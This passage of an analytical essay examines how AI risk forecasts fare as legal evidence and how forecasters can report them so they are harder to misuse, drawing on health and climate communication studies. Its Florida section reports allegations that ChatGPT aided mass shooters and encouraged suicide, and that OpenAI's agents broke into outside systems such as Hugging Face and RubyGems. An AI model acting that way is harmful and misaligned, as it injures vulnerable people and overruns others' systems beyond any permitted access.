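The hearsay objection that worked against Russell's figures won't keep out most of these statements. Courts distrust hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the absent speaker. A company can't raise that concern about its own chief executive, whom it can call to explain the remark. Federal rules therefore don't count a party's own statement as hearsay when an opponent offers it as evidence, and California's Evidence Code makes an exception for such statements.

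According to the federal rule's official notes, these statements don't have to be based on firsthand knowledge or meet the usual limits on opinions. A jury may therefore hear a chief executive's guess even when it can't hear a professor's report of the same guess. The law allows this because of who is speaking, and doesn't require a finding that the guess is reliable.

The exception works only against the party that made the statement, so the plaintiffs can't use Amodei's 25 percent to prove danger in Google's case too. They would need statements from Google's own leaders. Russell said in his deposition that the head of Google DeepMind had told him about being in a race he couldn't pull out of. Russell could testify to that as someone who heard it, rather than repeating a number he had read.

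California also generally requires that the speaker had authority to speak for the company on the subject. Amodei plainly has that authority, but Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, may not. The federal rule is broader and covers employees' statements about matters within their jobs.

Altman's June 2015 remark is the hardest to use in the nonprofits' suit. He made it about six months before OpenAI was founded, and he is not a defendant. OpenAI can argue that he wasn't speaking for the company because it didn't exist yet. The remark would have been easier to use in *Musk v. Altman*, where he was a defendant.

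Plaintiffs can also avoid the hearsay rule by using a statement only to show what a company's leaders knew or believed. Amodei's estimate is good evidence that he thought the danger serious while his company went on building more capable models, but weak evidence that the danger is 25 percent, since he didn't derive the figure from data that a court could examine. Anthropic could say that its chief executive was only guessing, but that would be awkward for a company that asks the public to take his warnings seriously. If such quotations start to win cases, lawyers will probably advise executives to stop giving numbers, and the public will know less about what they think.

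The prejudice argument should matter less in San Francisco. California judges decide claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury, so the forecasts could not frighten jurors. The judge could hear the forecasts and give them little weight. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the suit.

### Florida's motion

Florida's case against OpenAI depends much less on forecasts. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed in June, alleges that ChatGPT has already helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

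The Next Web's *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (2026) describes a list of incidents, including a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. The motion also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. News reports of the motion mention no date for AGI and no probability of catastrophe.

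An injunction controls future conduct, so Florida still has to argue that more harm is likely. The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI's agents will break into other systems again if nothing changes, and Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that sort of forecast. The incidents are weaker evidence of how bad the next break-in will be. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, note that most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

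Florida's other argument relies on OpenAI's own statements. The motion calls this a rare injunction that the defendants have publicly endorsed, because they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But a company can want industry-wide rules without wanting a court to stop it alone while its rivals continue. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It also said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. That weakens the case for an urgent order, though the pause is voluntary and OpenAI could end it at any time. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

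Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If the states win, a judge may have to decide whether a model that doesn't exist yet will behave well once it starts improving itself, and would need an expert to forecast that.

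## How to report forecasts so that they are harder to misuse

Forecasters can't control how a senator or a plaintiff's lawyer uses their numbers, but they usually write the first summary, and many later accounts copy it. Researchers have tested ways of reporting health studies and climate risks far more thoroughly than ways of reporting AI forecasts, but much of what they found probably applies to them too.

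### Where exaggeration begins

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper did, for example by announcing that wine causes cancer when the paper only linked the two. Between 33 and 40 percent of the releases exaggerated, depending on the kind of claim.

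*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated in each study.

| Kind of claim | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release didn't | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release didn't |
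|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusion about people from animal research | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The result for advice didn't hold up, perhaps because exaggeration was poorly defined. A press officer who added a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would have counted as exaggerating.

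Exaggeration gained the universities little extra coverage. In 2011, newspapers covered 57 percent of the releases that overstated a correlation and 50 percent of those that didn't, a difference that chance could explain. But a Dutch study of 129 releases found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

These studies can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because an exciting result might lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. To test whether they did, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication. For some releases, the researchers suggested claims that matched the evidence. For others, they proposed adding a sentence on whether the study could show causation, such as "this was an observational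 study, which does not allow us to conclude" that wine caused the cancer. Some releases got both changes, and the rest got a trivial one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press officers could refuse the changes, and they rejected 45 of the 111 proposed sentences.

The randomized comparison found small effects. Headlines matched the evidence 56 percent of the time when the researchers had suggested better claims and 52 percent of the time when they hadn't. Stories included a statement about causation 15 percent of the time when the researchers had tried to add one and 10 percent of the time when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Many press officers in the comparison group had already started writing more carefully, which made any effect harder to detect.

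The researchers also compared releases by what they finally contained. A statement about causation appeared in 20 percent of the stories based on releases that included one, and in none of the stories based on releases that didn't. This comparison was not randomized, but it is hard to see where else journalists would have found the statement. A caveat left out of the first summary will therefore probably be missing from the news stories too, while one that is included will probably reach about a fifth of them. The trial found no evidence that either change reduced the universities' news coverage.

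Publicity about the problem may also have helped. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that 28 percent of releases overstated a correlation in early 2014, before Sumner's paper came out, and 13 percent did in early 2015, after it. The rate in 2011 was 19 percent, so part of the fall may be ordinary fluctuation. Overstatement in the news fell only from 30 to 20 percent, which could be chance. Bratton and colleagues calculate that a small fall should be expected, because journalists overstate about 15 percent of the time even when the release doesn't.

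### Words, ranges and trust

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, tried to prevent misreading by giving probability words fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to read sentences from the 2007 report and estimate the probabilities the words conveyed. Readers' estimates differed significantly from the official values, even when they could look up the official meanings.

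Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 groups in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Participants read eight sentences and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant, according to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*. Their estimates were closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that people sometimes rank such terms in the wrong order.

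Printing the numbers next to a word such as "likely" brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organizations still prefer words, partly to avoid seeming more precise than they are. But a newspaper that turned ESPAI's median of 5 percent into "unlikely" could make the risk sound larger than the researchers meant.

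Forecasters may worry that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020, using statements such as one that an unemployment estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower". *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this and related research. The loss of trust was small and came mostly from vague words rather than numerical ranges. A forecaster who prints "5.3 to 66 hours" after an estimate of 12 hours therefore risks losing less trust than one who writes that the true figure might be quite different.

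Caveats don't seem to bore readers. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people read science stories with and without a closing caveat, such as a call for more research. Readers judged the researchers more cautious when there was a caveat, and found the stories just as interesting. Caveats made no difference to which press releases journalism students chose to publish in a mock newsroom.

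### What AI forecasts do to public opinion

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts raised worry about job loss but didn't change support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. When each forecast group was compared separately with the group that read no forecast, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that the later date may have seemed more credible.

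UC Merced's announcement, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reported the 2060 result but also stated that shorter timelines had made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. According to the abstract, which the political science department posted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase that concern. Sumner's team would probably have counted the announcement's claim as exaggeration.

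Arguments may change people's opinions more than forecast dates do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, most of whom read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The comparison with Menon and Zhang is loose, because the statements also promised policies and the two teams asked different questions.

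Quoting surveys may persuade the public less than campaigners expect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of several arguments that AI is dangerous, in which the appeal to expert opinion raised people's estimates of the risk least.

A misquoted date may therefore affect public opinion less than campaigners hope or their critics fear. It can still matter in a bill or a court filing, where only a few people with authority need to believe it. None of these experiments compared different ways of reporting the same AI forecast, so the evidence for the practices below comes from health and climate research, and some of the practices are supported only by reasoning.

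### Seven practices

| Practice | Distortion it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Print the question beside the number | Writers change the event, as when disempowerment dropped out of the slogan about extinction | Mostly reasoning; the climate experiments show that readers reinterpret words even when they can look up the definition |
| Report every version of the question, with the spread of answers | Advocates pick one date and hide the disagreement | Experiments suggest that ranges cost little trust, but not that they prevent picking |
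| Name who was asked and who answered | Respondents become "AI researchers", or random assignment looks like refusal | Reasoning, and the history of ESPAI |
| State conditions in the same sentence as the figure | A conditional forecast becomes a plain prediction | Reasoning from how often journalists drop separate caveats |
| List claims that the result does not support | An opinion becomes a measurement of risk | The press release trial, though its randomized comparison was inconclusive |
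| Publish corrections at the original address | People keep citing the old version | Reasoning |
| Deposit the data and code | Nobody can recheck the number or defend the method in court | Reasoning from court rulings, and one reanalysis of ESPAI |

Publishing the wording of poll questions takes little effort. AIPI published the complete text of every question and full tables of answers with its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters. Critics can therefore check for loaded questions without asking AIPI for anything. The sample may still be unrepresentative, because AIPI recruited respondents through opt-in web panels.

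ESPAI shows why one version of a question is not enough. The 50 percent date was 24 years away when the question was about tasks and 93 years away when it was about occupations. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level ability their own fields had come since they started working in them. Extending those answers at a constant pace gave a median of 19 years. This third method covers one field at a time, so it doesn't settle which of the other two is better, but a reader who sees all three results is unlikely to think that researchers agree on a date.

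The choice of average also affects how readers interpret a forecast. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey in which members of the public guessed when AI researchers would expect AI to have subjective experience. The researchers' median date was 2050. The public's median guess was 2035 and its mean guess was about 2076, so a reader who saw only one of these would think the public had guessed much too early or much too late. The survey's tables include both averages and keep answers in years separate from answers in probabilities.

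*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, proposes replacing a single probability with separate weights for the evidence for and against an outcome. Suppose an expert gives the evidence for catastrophe a weight of 5 percent and the evidence against it a weight of 35 percent. The remaining 60 percent represents ignorance, so the expert would report a range from 5 to 65 percent. An official could then distinguish an expert who thinks the risk is low from one who doesn't know. The method doesn't ensure that the numbers have any basis, because an expert could invent both weights.

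The third practice would have spared AI Impacts some criticism of its 2022 survey. Grace thinks the survey's terse description may have contributed to misunderstandings of its method. AI Impacts later published a diagram of how many people received each question. If it had printed that diagram beside the 2022 results, fewer critics would have concluded from a question's 149 answers that hundreds of people had refused to answer it.

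A list of claims that a forecast does not support should name the misreadings the forecaster expects. For example, the AAAI's survey on whether scaling would yield AGI could have included the sentence "We did not ask when AGI will arrive." A reader could quote that sentence against a careless user more easily than a general warning about uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its LEAP results in the report itself, and the AI Futures Project added its clarification to the *AI 2027* foreword, so people who follow an old link can find the changes. Forecasters should also keep the old figure visible with its date, because a brief or a hearing record may already quote it, and replacing it without notice would make an accurate quotation look made up.

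Depositing the data matters most in court, where Stuart Russell's opinion on catastrophe failed because he relied on other people's numbers. An expert who downloads a survey's anonymous answers, reruns the analysis and tests other analytic choices can testify about that work and answer questions on it, as Tom Adamczewski could about his reanalysis of ESPAI. The expert could also show a judge how much the result depends on the method. Sumner's and Adams' teams both posted their data, so a critic of their findings can reanalyze it in the same way.

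### Rewriting a summary of ESPAI 2023

A press officer could write this misleading summary without inventing a figure:

> AI experts predict that machines will outperform humans at everything by 2047. Half of them see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The findings, from the largest survey of leading researchers, give governments less than 25 years to prepare.

The following version is harder to misuse:

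> In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people if science continues undisrupted. They gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Depending on the wording of the question, 41 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment. The 2,778 respondents were 15 percent of those invited. Their answers show what they thought in October 2023, not how large the risk is or when anyone will lose a job.

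In the first sentence, "AI experts" becomes "AI researchers who answered", so anyone who extends the result to the whole field has to change the wording. "Will" becomes "a 50 percent chance" because the forecast gives equal odds of a later date. "Could do" replaces "outperform" because the survey question was about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The condition about science comes right after the forecast for tasks because it applied only to that question. The date for occupations is in the same sentence as 2047, so a writer who wants only one of them has to cut the sentence.

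The second sentence restores disempowerment and gives a range instead of "half". It reports the share of people who gave at least 10 percent rather than the median, which is less stable.

The last sentence drops "largest", which is out of date, and "leading", which the team never measured. The claim that governments have 25 years to prepare is also gone, because it treats a date with a 50 percent probability as a deadline. The response rate, the month and the limits of the survey replace it. The same respondents gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. An official planning for an unwelcome surprise would care more about that date, so a summary for such an official should include it.

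Each sentence also has to be clear enough not to mislead readers when quoted alone, since most journalists will leave out a separate caveat. If a newspaper printed only the second sentence, its readers would still know that the figure came from respondents and that it covered more than extinction.

### When users prefer the short version

The safer summary is more than twice as long as the misleading one, and fewer people may share it. Stavrova and colleagues analyzed about 2.2 million Twitter (now X) posts about research. Posts that were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more uncertain than the same person's usual posts got about 4 percent fewer reposts. In an experiment with 292 people, the researchers used ChatGPT to write confident and hesitant versions of ten posts. People trusted the hesitant versions less and were somewhat less willing to share them.

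The experiment probably overstates how many readers a forecaster would lose through good reporting. In one example, the original post said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of protein. ChatGPT's confident version said the study "unequivocally" demonstrated the effect, while the hesitant one said it suggested that the probiotic "might potentially" help. An accurate summary would fall between the two. The safer ESPAI summary states its figures plainly, without "might" or "potentially". A forecaster should still expect to lose some readers, because a sentence with two dates and a condition is harder to repeat than a slogan.

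Users who pick the figure that suits their case are a bigger problem. The abstract of the 2023 ESPAI paper included the condition that science continues undisrupted, both dates (2047 and 2116), and the finding that 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. People still mostly quoted the earlier date. Adamczewski's merged curve leaves only one date to quote, but it conflicts with the advice to report every version and hides the gap between the two dates. Putting both dates in one sentence keeps the gap visible, but nobody has tested whether it makes people less likely to quote only one.

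The health trials don't show whether better reporting prevents deliberate misuse either, because they dealt with journalists, who often copy press releases because they are short of time. A lobbyist who wants an early date will read the whole paper and still quote only 2047. Good reporting probably won't stop the lobbyist, but it helps people respond. A lawyer can read out the forecaster's own list of unsupported claims, and a committee's staff can find the later date in minutes.

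People who make forecasts to support a cause have a reason not to disclose their methods, because disclosure can help their opponents. Senate staff who disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to estimate job losses gave their opponents a way to attack the estimate. A rule requiring witnesses and sponsors to file the source and method behind any forecast they cite would remove the advantage of not disclosing them.
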